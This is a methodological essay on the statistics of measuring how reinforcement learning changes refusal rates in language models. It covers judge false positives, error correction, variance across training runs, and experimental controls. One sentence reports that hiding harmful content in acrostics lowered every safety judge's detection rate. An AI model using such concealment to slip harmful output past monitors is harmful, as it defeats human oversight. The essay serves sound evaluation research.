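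A judge with high agreement can still have a substantial false-positive rate. All five of the judge's errors were false positives. The two agreement figures imply that roughly half of the 97 responses were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 10% of those. The errors were also uneven between arms. In a control condition on the model RWKV-6, the judge reported 32.3% harmful compliance, but the raters found it in only 1 of 17 responses (5.9%). Bosco and Srinivasan point out that this error made their own result look weaker than it was. The same error could just as easily exaggerate the effect in another study.

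Good validation results on one dataset also don't carry over to others. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores from 45 to 90 out of 100 for Llama Guard 3 on five datasets. F1 combines a judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) with its sensitivity. *SafeChain* (2025) tested four judges on the long answers of reasoning models and found Llama Guard the most accurate, at 88.2%. Its error rate of about 12% is still large compared with a change of 4 or 5 percentage points in the refusal rate.

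### Labelling responses by hand

The most direct check is for people to label a random sample of responses from every arm. The sample has to include responses that the judge labelled safe, or the check won't find harm that the judge missed. Raters shouldn't be told which checkpoint wrote a response, although they may recognise an RL-trained model by its style. They also shouldn't see the judge's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulled the human labels towards it.

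Human labels also contain errors. Bosco and Srinivasan's two raters agreed about compliance on 89% of responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an annotator who relabelled 124 responses after a break gave 93% of them the same label as before. These errors do less damage than a judge's if they are equally common in every arm, which blinding makes more likely.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. This would expose a gross failure but could easily miss the rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 12% in the worked example. With 100 harmless responses from each checkpoint, that rise would be statistically significant only about 43% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 245 harmless responses from each checkpoint.

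### Correcting the measured rate

Human labels also make it possible to correct the judge's figures. Solving the error formula for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two epidemiologists who used it to correct for errors in medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the worked example, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 before RL and (0.198 − 0.12) / 0.78 after it. Both equal 10%, so the false change disappears.

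The price is extra uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. A worse judge makes the denominator smaller and the variance larger. Halving Se + Sp − 1 from 0.8 to 0.4 quadruples this factor's contribution to the variance. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human labels even with unlimited test responses.

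*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting post-RL results with judge error rates measured only on the starting checkpoint can be worse than not correcting them. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stayed the same. If they changed, it divides the resulting mismatch by Se + Sp − 1 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which makes the mismatch larger.

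PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, starts instead from the average human label for a checkpoint. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The multiple is set to minimise the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge has little influence. The table shows what each method would give on average in the worked example, assuming that the checkpoints are independent and that each has 200 responses with human labels and another 400 with only a judge's label.

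| Method | Human labels | Estimated change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | +6.3 | +1.2 to +11.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the starting checkpoint only | 200 | +7.4 | +1.2 to +13.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 400 | 0 | −9.3 to +9.3 |
| Human labels alone | 400 | 0 | −5.9 to +5.9 |
| PPI++, separate for each checkpoint | 400 | 0 | −4.9 to +4.9 |

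The true change is zero, but the first two intervals exclude zero. Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates gives the right answer, but its interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone. PPI++ gives a slightly narrower interval than the human labels alone. Once a researcher has labelled 200 responses from each checkpoint, the judge adds only a little precision.

Fiedler's real-data example is more extreme, though it concerns accuracy on biology questions, not refusals. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. A judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate, and correction with shared error rates made it look 33 points less accurate. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference, at 14.9 points.

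Fiedler recommends reporting how much Se + Sp − 1 differs between the models, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove that the same correction is safe for both. Suppose a judge becomes harsher after RL, with sensitivity rising from 90% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 12%. Se + Sp − 1 stays at 0.85, but the measured refusal rate rises by 7 points even if the true rate hasn't changed. Readers therefore need to see sensitivity and specificity separately for each checkpoint.

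Correction also fails when there are too few labels or the judge is too insensitive. In the study of product recommendations, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge that missed most failures by customer-service agents, points out that a near-zero rate measured by such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

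### Using two judges

A second judge costs far less than human labels. If both judges find a similar change, an error peculiar to one of them is less likely to explain it. It is useful to report, for each checkpoint, how many responses both judges flagged, only one flagged, and neither flagged. If RL sharply increases the number that only one judge flags, the judges' errors or definitions probably matter more than before.

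Disagreements between judges also show where human labels are most useful. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were harmless. At most three of those were harmful according to the human labels, because Llama Guard 3, one of the eight judges, missed only three harmful responses in total. The 112 responses on which the judges disagreed included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Disagreement between two judges would identify harmful responses less reliably than disagreement among eight, and many of the responses in this dataset were probably plain refusals, which are easy to label.

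Agreement among judges is weaker evidence that they are right when they share blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the humans. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), hiding harmful content in acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell a message, lowered the detection rates of all seven judges. A random sample of the responses on which judges agree therefore needs human labels too.

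Cho and colleagues measured a 5.8-point rise in harm in their 32-billion-parameter model. An increase of about 6 points in the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate could have produced the whole rise. Harm also rose under their second judge, DeBERTa, which makes an error by HarmBench alone less likely, but the same change in writing style could have caused errors in both judges.

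## How many training runs, prompts and samples does a comparison need?

Even if the judge labels every response correctly, a measured change in refusals depends partly on which training run, test prompts and sampled responses the researcher happened to get. The variances from these three sources add up, so the researcher can work out before training which source will most limit the precision of the result.

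### The variance of a measured change

Suppose a researcher runs one recipe R times from the same starting checkpoint. Each trained model answers the same P prompts K times, and so does the starting checkpoint. The variance of D, the average change in the refusal rate, is then

Var(D) = σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(run × prompt)/(R·P) + σ²(decoding)/(R·P·K) + σ²(start)/(P·K)

Each σ² is a variance component, the part of the total variance that comes from one source. The run component measures how much the average refusal rate differs between training runs. The prompt component measures how much the average effect of RL differs between prompts. The run-by-prompt component measures how much trained models differ in which prompts they refuse, beyond the difference in their average refusal rates. The last two components come from random sampling of responses, one for the trained models and one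 for the starting checkpoint.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to study small agents in a grid world, with maps in place of prompts. The formula comes from generalizability theory, which statisticians developed for test scores and ratings.

The table below uses invented variance components. The standard deviation is 4 points for runs, 10 for prompts and 10 for the run-by-prompt interaction. The decoding variance is 200 squared points after RL and 180 before. With one run and 400 prompts, the terms other than the run term together give a standard error of 1.2 points, as in the paired analysis of the first worked example.

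| Runs | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Run term | All other terms | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 16 | 1.45 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 16 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 16 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 400 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 1.5 |

The last three rows each use 4,000 responses from trained models. Using ten times as many prompts or samples barely reduces the standard error of a study with one run, because neither P nor K divides the run term. Even with unlimited prompts and samples, the standard error would be 4.0 points, giving a 95% margin of ±7.8 points.

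The prompt term matters only for claims that go beyond the prompts in the test. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without, and tested all of them on the same 64 maps. Estimating the gap between the two kinds to within 5 points would take 21 pairs of runs for those 64 maps, but 178 pairs for new maps of the same type. Adding maps would take much less work than training the extra pairs. Similarly, a claim based on SORRY-Bench scores has to account for the prompt term only if it extends to harmful requests in general.

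The formula omits the chat template, the temperature and the judge because they are choices, not random draws. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction. Averaging reduces the noise from test items, prompt wordings and repeated samples, but collecting more data does not remove the effect of a fixed temperature or scoring method. Verma reports an unresolved discrepancy that may have this kind of cause. Two evaluations of the same search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%.

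### A fixed checkpoint or a second trained arm

The formula treats the starting checkpoint as fixed. This is correct when measuring what a recipe does to this particular checkpoint, since every run begins from the same weights.

Many questions instead require comparing two trained arms, such as RL with and without a KL penalty. Both arms vary between runs, so with n runs per arm and the same spread in each, the run term becomes 2σ²(run)/n, twice as large as in a comparison with a fixed checkpoint. The run-by-prompt and decoding terms also double, and the term for the starting checkpoint drops out.

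Using the same seeds in both arms could reduce the run term if seeds that give high results in one arm tend to give high results in the other. The reduction was small in Reveron-Fonseca's study. The standard deviations between runs were 8.7 and 8.2 points in the two arms, so the difference between two unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0 points. The study's power calculation implies about 11.6 for runs that shared a seed. Sharing seeds requires no extra runs, but it probably helps little in language-model RL too, since Sahu and Pandey found that the seed number alone explained at most a tenth of the variance.

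### How many runs a difference takes

Suppose the test has enough prompts that only the run term matters. The standard error of the difference between two arms is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation between runs. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference significant if it exceeds zα = 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ must be larger by another zβ = 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs in each arm:

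n = 2(zα + zβ)²σ²/Δ²

Verma applies this formula with σ = 0.05 and gets about 16, 44 and 99 runs per arm for differences of 5, 3 and 2 points. The table adds σ = 0.04 and the comparison with a fixed checkpoint, which halves the number of runs per arm. All the figures are rounded up.

| True difference | Two arms, σ = 0.05 | Two arms, σ = 0.04 | Fixed checkpoint, σ = 0.05 | Fixed checkpoint, σ = 0.04 |
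|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 per arm | 11 per arm | 8 | 6 |
| 3 points | 44 per arm | 28 per arm | 22 | 14 |
| 2 points | 99 per arm | 63 per arm | 50 | 32 |

The σ of 0.05 is Verma's figure for RL runs scored on task performance, and the σ of 0.04 comes from supervised fine-tuning, so neither was measured on refusals after RL. If σ for refusals after RL is twice as large, every number in the table should be four times as large.

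Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting small effects quickly becomes impractical. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation for their Greek-language models after discovering how much results varied across their three seeds. For 90% power they would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points.

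With three runs per arm and σ = 0.05, a t-test would detect a true 5-point difference only about 16% of the time. This contradicts a caption in Verma's book that calls a 5-point gain "already defensible at three" seeds.

The formula needs the spread between complete training runs. Verma warns against substituting the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set. The word "seed" can also cause confusion. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each, but the seeds controlled only how a finished model sampled its answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on mathematics tests with 30 or 40 problems. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above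 9.1 points. Their advice to average at least ten evaluations is sensible for such small tests, but a result averaged over ten sampling seeds still describes a single training run.

A researcher who can't do more runs can try to lower σ. Verma found that training with weights stored in 4-bit precision gave about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation of the usual 16-bit training, which cut the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. But the result then applies to the 4-bit recipe. Verma had earlier claimed that the two recipes gave equally good models, but withdrew the claim because it rested on a single seed.

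### When there are only a few runs

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is correct only when σ is known. In practice the researcher estimates σ from the same few runs, so the estimate is imprecise. The t distribution accounts for this with a larger multiplier. For a comparison with a fixed checkpoint, it is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten.

The table gives the half-width of a 95% interval, in points, when the estimated standard deviation is 4 points and prompt noise is negligible.

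| Runs in each trained arm | Fixed checkpoint, σ treated as known | Fixed checkpoint, σ estimated | Two arms, σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 35.9 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Three runs against a fixed checkpoint therefore give a margin of about 10 points, five runs about 5, and ten runs about 3. With two or three runs per arm, the two-arm interval is narrower than the fixed-checkpoint interval because it uses twice as many runs to estimate σ, assuming that both arms have the same σ.

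The correction matters less for planning a large study, but for small studies it is severe. At 80% power, it adds about one run per arm to a two-arm comparison and about two runs to a comparison with a fixed checkpoint. If σ is 4 points, the minimum detectable effect against a fixed checkpoint is 13 points with three runs, 6.7 with five and 4.0 with ten. Cho and colleagues measured a rise of 5.8 points in their 32-billion-parameter model. If runs of their recipe vary this much, detecting that rise would take about six of them.

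Three runs that happen to agree are not good evidence that a recipe is stable. If the true σ is 4 points, three runs will have a standard deviation below 2 points about 22% of the time, and the interval computed from them will then be at most half its typical width.

A single run gives no estimate of σ. The sample variance divides the sum of squared distances from the average by n − 1, and with one run both the sum and the divisor are zero. Testing the run on thousands of prompts doesn't help, because chance variation in training still affects its average across them. Verma accepts a single run for quantities that many prompts can measure precisely within one model, such as how well a technique for faster text generation works, but not for a 2-point gain from training.

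Researchers in deep RL, who mostly trained neural networks to play games or control simulated robots, encountered this problem years earlier. According to Reveron-Fonseca's review, Henderson and colleagues (2018) showed that results can change with the seed and implementation details, and Colas and colleagues (2018) applied power calculations to the problem. For studies that can do only a few runs, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended interval estimates and robust averages such as the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results.

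The interquartile mean is less suitable for safety, where a run that lost its refusals may be the most important one. Finding such runs takes many repeats. If 10% of runs lose their refusals, three runs have a 27% chance of including at least one such run, and raising that chance to 95% takes 29 runs.

### Repeated samples and related prompts

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces decoding noise, but responses to the same prompt tend to agree. The formula for near-duplicate prompts therefore applies here too, and k responses to one prompt are worth only

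k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

responses to different prompts. However large k becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for ten models early in GRPO training and found values from 0.03 to 0.67. Four answers to one problem were therefore worth between 3.7 and 1.3 independent answers. Their problems were mathematical, and ρ could easily be higher for refusals, since models refuse many harmful requests every time. In the invented example above, with a refusal rate of 88% after RL, ρ is 0.81, and ten responses to one prompt are worth only 1.2.

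Repeated samples help more in a paired before-and-after comparison, where decoding noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. In the invented example with one run, taking four samples per prompt from each checkpoint instead of one cuts the variance from prompts and decoding by about half. This makes 400 prompts about as informative as 790 with one sample each. Using 1,600 different prompts with one sample each would require the same number of samples and reduce the variance further, if the researcher has that many suitable prompts.

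In Miller's worked example, which has 198 questions spread evenly over every level of difficulty, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing by question and averaging over answers together reduced noise by a factor of 3 to 6 in one example. Neither method reduces the variance between training runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, evaluating each run three times instead of once only lowered the number of pairs of runs needed to detect a 5-point gap from 43 to 36.

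Reducing each run to a yes-or-no result loses most of this precision. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" its task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold in two consecutive tests. When the same saved agents with memory took the tests again, the result changed for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would take 93 pairs of runs, compared with 11 pairs for the same difference in average success. An RL study that counts how many runs "stayed safe" would lose precision in the same way.

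The threefold increase in the standard error that Miller found for related questions came from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. For a before-and-after comparison, the standard error should be calculated from the changes within each group of related questions, not from the two sets of scores. If a refusal test contains several rewordings of each request, a simple approach is to average the change over the rewordings and count each original request once.

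Trained models can form groups too, when they share a starting model. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with their starting models and divided each accuracy gain into parts, including one from finishing within the token limit more often and one from being right more often after finishing. But the 20 models had only seven starting models among them. When Yang resampled those seven instead of the test problems, the intervals for the two parts widened until they overlapped.

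### Tests for paired results

For a claim about two particular models, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the models differ. In the first worked example, 20 prompts went from refusal to compliance, 4 went the other way, and 376 didn't change. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4 would occur with probability 0.0015.

This test can't support conclusions about a training recipe, because it treats the two models as fixed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an RL study with up to 32 seeds per comparison, uses McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes but treats the training seed as the unit that must be repeated. For differences in scores, it uses a sign-flip test, which calculates the difference for each seed, reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination, and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero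 as the observed total.

In a sign-flip test on n runs, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2ⁿ, even if every run changes in the same direction. That minimum is 0.25 for three runs, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so the test needs at least six runs to reach the 5% level. A t-test can reach that level with three runs, but it assumes that results are roughly normally distributed across runs. That assumption would be badly wrong if runs split into two groups, as they seemed to do in Sahu and Pandey's hardest task.

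### Refusal rates near 0 or 100%

The usual standard error is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model refuses all 400 prompts, √(p(1 − p)/n) is zero, which would imply that the model never complies with a harmful request. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem for success rates by assuming at first that every rate is equally likely, then updating on the data. After s successes in n attempts, this gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. For a model that complied with 0 of 400 harmful requests, the compliance rate is below 0.74% with 95% probability under this method.

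The ceiling effect also raises the number of prompts a test needs. If RL halves the odds of refusal, an unpaired comparison needs 138 prompts to detect the change with 80% power when the refusal rate starts at 70%, but about 4,700 when it starts at 99.5%.

McNemar's test has no power here for a similar reason. If five prompts change, the p-value is at least 0.0625 even when all five go from refusal to compliance, so at least six must change before the result can be significant at the 0.05 level.

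The spread between runs is also lopsided when refusal rates are near 100%. A recipe that averages 98% refusals can produce a run at 90% but none above 100%, so a symmetric interval may include impossible values. Converting each run's rate to log-odds before applying the t distribution avoids this. A run with a rate of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds and needs a small adjustment first, such as adding half a refusal and half a compliance to its counts.

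### Several benchmarks at once

A study that tests ten benchmarks at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if RL changes nothing and the tests are independent. Holm's method controls this risk with more power than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

This protection requires 70% more runs at a significance level of 0.005, because zα rises from 1.96 to 2.81. Detecting a 5-point difference at σ = 0.05 then takes 27 runs per arm instead of 16. Naming one main benchmark before training avoids the extra runs, because the others can then be treated as exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca fixed three main comparisons in advance and corrected for all three, but carried out only two.

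Correcting within groups of tests is a weaker safeguard against false positives. *Probe with Participation Trophies* divides 290 tests into seven families and applies Holm's method within each. Each family then has up to a 5% chance of at least one false positive, so the chance across seven independent families is up to 30%.

Neither correction accounts for chance variation between training runs, because all ten benchmarks test a model from the same run. Agreement among the benchmarks shows how broadly that model changed, but not whether another run would produce the same change.

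Selecting the most striking result causes a related bias. Verma chose a checkpoint of a search agent that had scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from TriviaQA, a factual quiz. The checkpoint scored 55.6% on a 500-question test. A researcher who evaluates refusals at many checkpoints and reports the worst will tend to exaggerate the decline in the same way, unless they measure the final figure on a fresh set of prompts.

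### Whether one factor changes the effect of another

Some claims concern an interaction. A researcher might ask, for example, whether a KL penalty protects refusals more in small models than in large ones. This takes four cells of training runs: small models with and without the penalty, and large models with and without it. The interaction is then

(small with − small without) − (large with − large without)

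Each of the four averages has a variance of σ²/n, so the interaction has a variance of 4σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n for a difference between two arms. The number of runs per cell is therefore

n = 4(zα + zβ)²σ²/Δ²

which is twice as many as for a two-arm difference of the same size. There are also twice as many cells, so the total is about four times as large. With σ = 0.04, detecting a 5-point difference takes 11 runs in each of two arms, or 22 in all. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes 21 runs in each of four cells, or 84. If the interaction is only half as large as the simple difference, the total rises to about 16 times as many runs.

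Some interactions need fewer training runs. When a researcher tests each trained model under two chat templates, any shift that affects a run equally under both templates cancels out. Only the spread of the within-run difference matters, and the second template requires no extra training. Comparing the effect of RL in two model families, each against its own fixed starting checkpoint, needs only as many runs as a two-arm comparison, because the checkpoints add no variation between runs.

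### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose one training run takes as much compute as generating and judging 10,000 responses, and the total budget is enough for 110,000 responses. The training figure is probably low, since a typical GRPO run in the study by Kulkarni and colleagues generated about 101,000 answers, and updating the model took more compute. Each trained model and the starting checkpoint answer every prompt once. The table shows the 95% half-width for two values of the standard deviation between runs, using the components from the start of this section. It applies the t multiplier to the terms that vary between runs and 1.96 to the rest.

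| Training runs | Prompts | Half-width if runs vary by 4 points | Half-width if runs vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | Can't be estimated | Can't be estimated |
| 3 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 3,333 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 909 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

If runs vary by 4 points, ten runs is the best choice in the table, even though it leaves fewer than 1,000 prompts. If they vary by only 1 point, eight runs with 3,333 prompts do better, because noise from the prompts and from the starting checkpoint's responses then matters more. Extra runs don't reduce that noise, so a study with more runs can also benefit from more prompts.

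Few refusal benchmarks have even 3,000 distinct requests, so it is often best to use all the suitable prompts and spend the rest of the budget on runs. Reveron-Fonseca suggests a short pilot, with several evaluations of each trained model, to estimate the components before the main experiment. The pilot's estimate of σ will be rough. With five runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so it is safer to plan for a value well above it.

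## What else changes during reinforcement learning, and which controls separate it?

All runs of a training recipe share the same data, prompt format, output length and stopping rule, so repeating the recipe cannot separate the effects of these parts. A researcher needs a control for each part that could plausibly affect refusals.

| What changes along with RL | How it could alter refusals | Control |
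|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up before RL | The model imitates answers that include more or fewer refusals | Test the checkpoint after the warm-up |
| New training prompts | Updates on these prompts spill over to harmful requests | Train on the same prompts without the outcome reward |
| Safety examples added or dropped | The model practises refusing more or less often | Give both arms the same share of safety examples |
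| New prompt format or tool syntax | The model learns different habits in the new format | Train with a reward for the format alone |
| Longer outputs | Longer reasoning can lead into or out of a refusal | Match output length |
| More updates or a weaker KL penalty | The model moves further from its safety training | Match steps and distance from the starting checkpoint |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its task score | The choice may favour checkpoints that refuse less | Fix the stopping rule before training |

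Testing the warm-up checkpoint and fixing the stopping rule require no extra training. The controls for data, safety examples, format and length usually each need a separate arm. Detecting a 5-point difference when runs vary by 4 points takes 11 runs per arm, so the main arm and these four controls would take 55 runs. Most researchers will have to pick the one or two rival explanations that seem most likely for their recipe.

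### Warm-up and training data

Warm-up training before RL can account for most of an apparent RL effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, Latif and colleagues found that unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% for the base model to 7.6% after RL, but only 4.6 points of that 31.4-point drop came during RL.

The warm-up may also change what RL does later. In *Olmo 3*, RL raised average accuracy by 1.8 points when it started from the SFT checkpoint and by 1.4 points when it started from the DPO checkpoint. Measuring refusals in both checkpoints before and after RL would show whether the effect of RL on refusals depends on DPO.

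To control for the training prompts, a researcher can fine-tune the starting checkpoint on all of its own answers to them, right or wrong. Fraser and colleagues used this kind of control for supervised fine-tuning. Keeping only the correct answers would reintroduce the outcome reward, which the control is meant to exclude.

The choice of RL data may matter a great deal. The Olmo 3 developers also ran RL directly on their 7-billion-parameter base model, once for each of five data sets. Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% on a mixture, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general chat. The base model's rate was 39.0%, so the effect of RL appears to have ranged from a 29-point decrease to a 17-point increase, depending on the data. The five models ranked in the same order on AILuminate.

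Seed variance can't easily explain a 45-point spread, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. A language model graded the chat answers, whereas programs checked the mathematics, code and instruction following. The developers also wrote a separate prompt template for each domain, so the data, type of reward and format all changed together.

RL data may include safety examples even if it has no safety category. Olmo 3's RL data has no such category, but about 7% of the Think prompts came from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an earlier family of open models. Tülu 3's training data included safety prompts, and none of the filters that *Olmo 3* lists for this source is described as removing them. A language model scored answers to the Tülu 3 prompts against a reference answer, so if some of the references were refusals, RL directly rewarded refusing. Running a classifier over the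 RL prompts would show how many were harmful requests.

Even if RL training includes no safety data, a fall in refusals has two possible explanations. RL itself may have eroded them, or they may have declined because the model was no longer trained on safety examples. An arm that continues SFT for a similar number of updates, also without safety examples, would help distinguish the two. If refusals fell equally in both arms, an effect specific to RL would not be needed to explain the fall.

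### Format, length and distance

When a checkpoint has rarely seen a prompt format, some of what it learns during RL is the format. The Olmo 3 developers found that simple templates worked much better than the usual chat markers when they started RL from the base model, which had seen little special formatting. A format-only arm helps separate this effect by giving a reward of 1 whenever the response has the requested form, whatever its content. For an agent, the equivalent is a reward for any tool call with valid syntax. The difference between this arm and the main one then reflects the effect of rewarding correct outcomes, including indirect effects such as longer answers.

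It is better to match response length during training, for example by applying the same length penalty in both arms, than to compare only responses of similar length afterward. Refusals tend to be short, so selecting on length partly selects on refusal and would bias the result. It is also better to test with a length limit that neither arm reaches.

The number of updates also matters. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's safety score rose much more after step 750 than before it. Researchers who stopped one method at 750 steps and another at 2,300 could easily mistake the effect of extra training for that of a better method.

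Runs with the same number of steps can move the model different distances, because the learning rate and the KL penalty affect how far each step moves it. Researchers can measure this distance as the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint on a fixed set of prompts. If they save several checkpoints from each run, they can plot refusal rate against distance and compare the arms at the same distance. But if RL preserves refusals because it moves the model less than SFT does, matching on distance removes the effect being studied, so the unmatched comparison is worth reporting too.

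Latif and colleagues trained a matched pair of models using evolution strategies instead of ordinary RL. This method scores 30 randomly altered copies of the model and moves the weights towards the better ones. Both runs trained VibeThinker-3B with the same prompts, safety reward and seed, but one added a pull back towards the starting weights. Unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with the pull and to 13.8% without it. The 95% interval for the difference between these two trained models was 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points.

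Latif and colleagues' GRPO run is not matched in this way. It used 1,000 training prompts instead of 30, and four-fifths of them were harmful instead of half. The researchers rightly don't attribute the difference in results to the training method.

### Choosing the checkpoint

Developers rarely stop RL at a step they fixed in advance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes a 13-billion-parameter model that scored lower on two mathematics tests after RL than an earlier development version, so the developers ran two more rounds of RL, one on each test's training set. For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, they ran RL from two DPO checkpoints and chose the final model by average benchmark score, answer length and an informal "vibe test".

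The choice of checkpoint can shift refusals in either direction. Developers may discard an obviously unsafe checkpoint after an informal test, whereas selecting by task score may favour one that attempts everything. Suppose that across the late checkpoints of a run, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of −0.5 with the task score. The highest task score among ten checkpoints is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that checkpoint lowers the expected refusal rate by 0.5 × 1.54 × 3, or 2.3 points.

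If fixing the step in advance is impractical, the researcher can at least fix the rule for choosing it and apply that rule to every arm. Latif and colleagues did something close to this. Validation reward peaked at iteration 150 of 300 in all three of their runs, and they tested that checkpoint.

### What a random reward shows

A random-reward arm keeps the prompts, format and number of steps but assigns rewards at random instead of using the checker. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), each answer earns a reward of 1 with a probability of one half. If refusals change as much in this arm as in the main one, the change did not depend on rewarding correct answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos included such an arm in their Greek study to check that RL's improvements in answer format came from the reward.

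*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, although the effects of lucky and unlucky answers might be expected to cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

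One explanation is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a common setting, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore restrains random rewards from making common tokens less likely, but not from making them more likely. On this account, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen was to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

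Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorisation, but it counts as leaked any question that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. This partly assumes the conclusion, since the model may have learned to solve some of those questions during RL.

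*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Results from the OLMo family are also mixed. The Olmo 3 developers trained their base model on random rewards and saw no gain on any benchmark, which they took as evidence that the test questions had not leaked into its training data. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports that some random-reward runs reached high accuracy when they started from OLMo checkpoints in the middle of training. If only some runs improve, a single run with no gain is weak evidence that random rewards have no effect, so the random-reward arm needs as many runs as the main arm.

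All these results concern accuracy, so random rewards may still change refusals. If random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies, a checkpoint that usually refuses might refuse even more. Comparing the random-reward arm with the starting checkpoint shows the effect of updates that carry no information about correctness, and comparing it with the main arm shows what that information adds. A paper that reports only the second comparison could miss a change that occurs in both arms.

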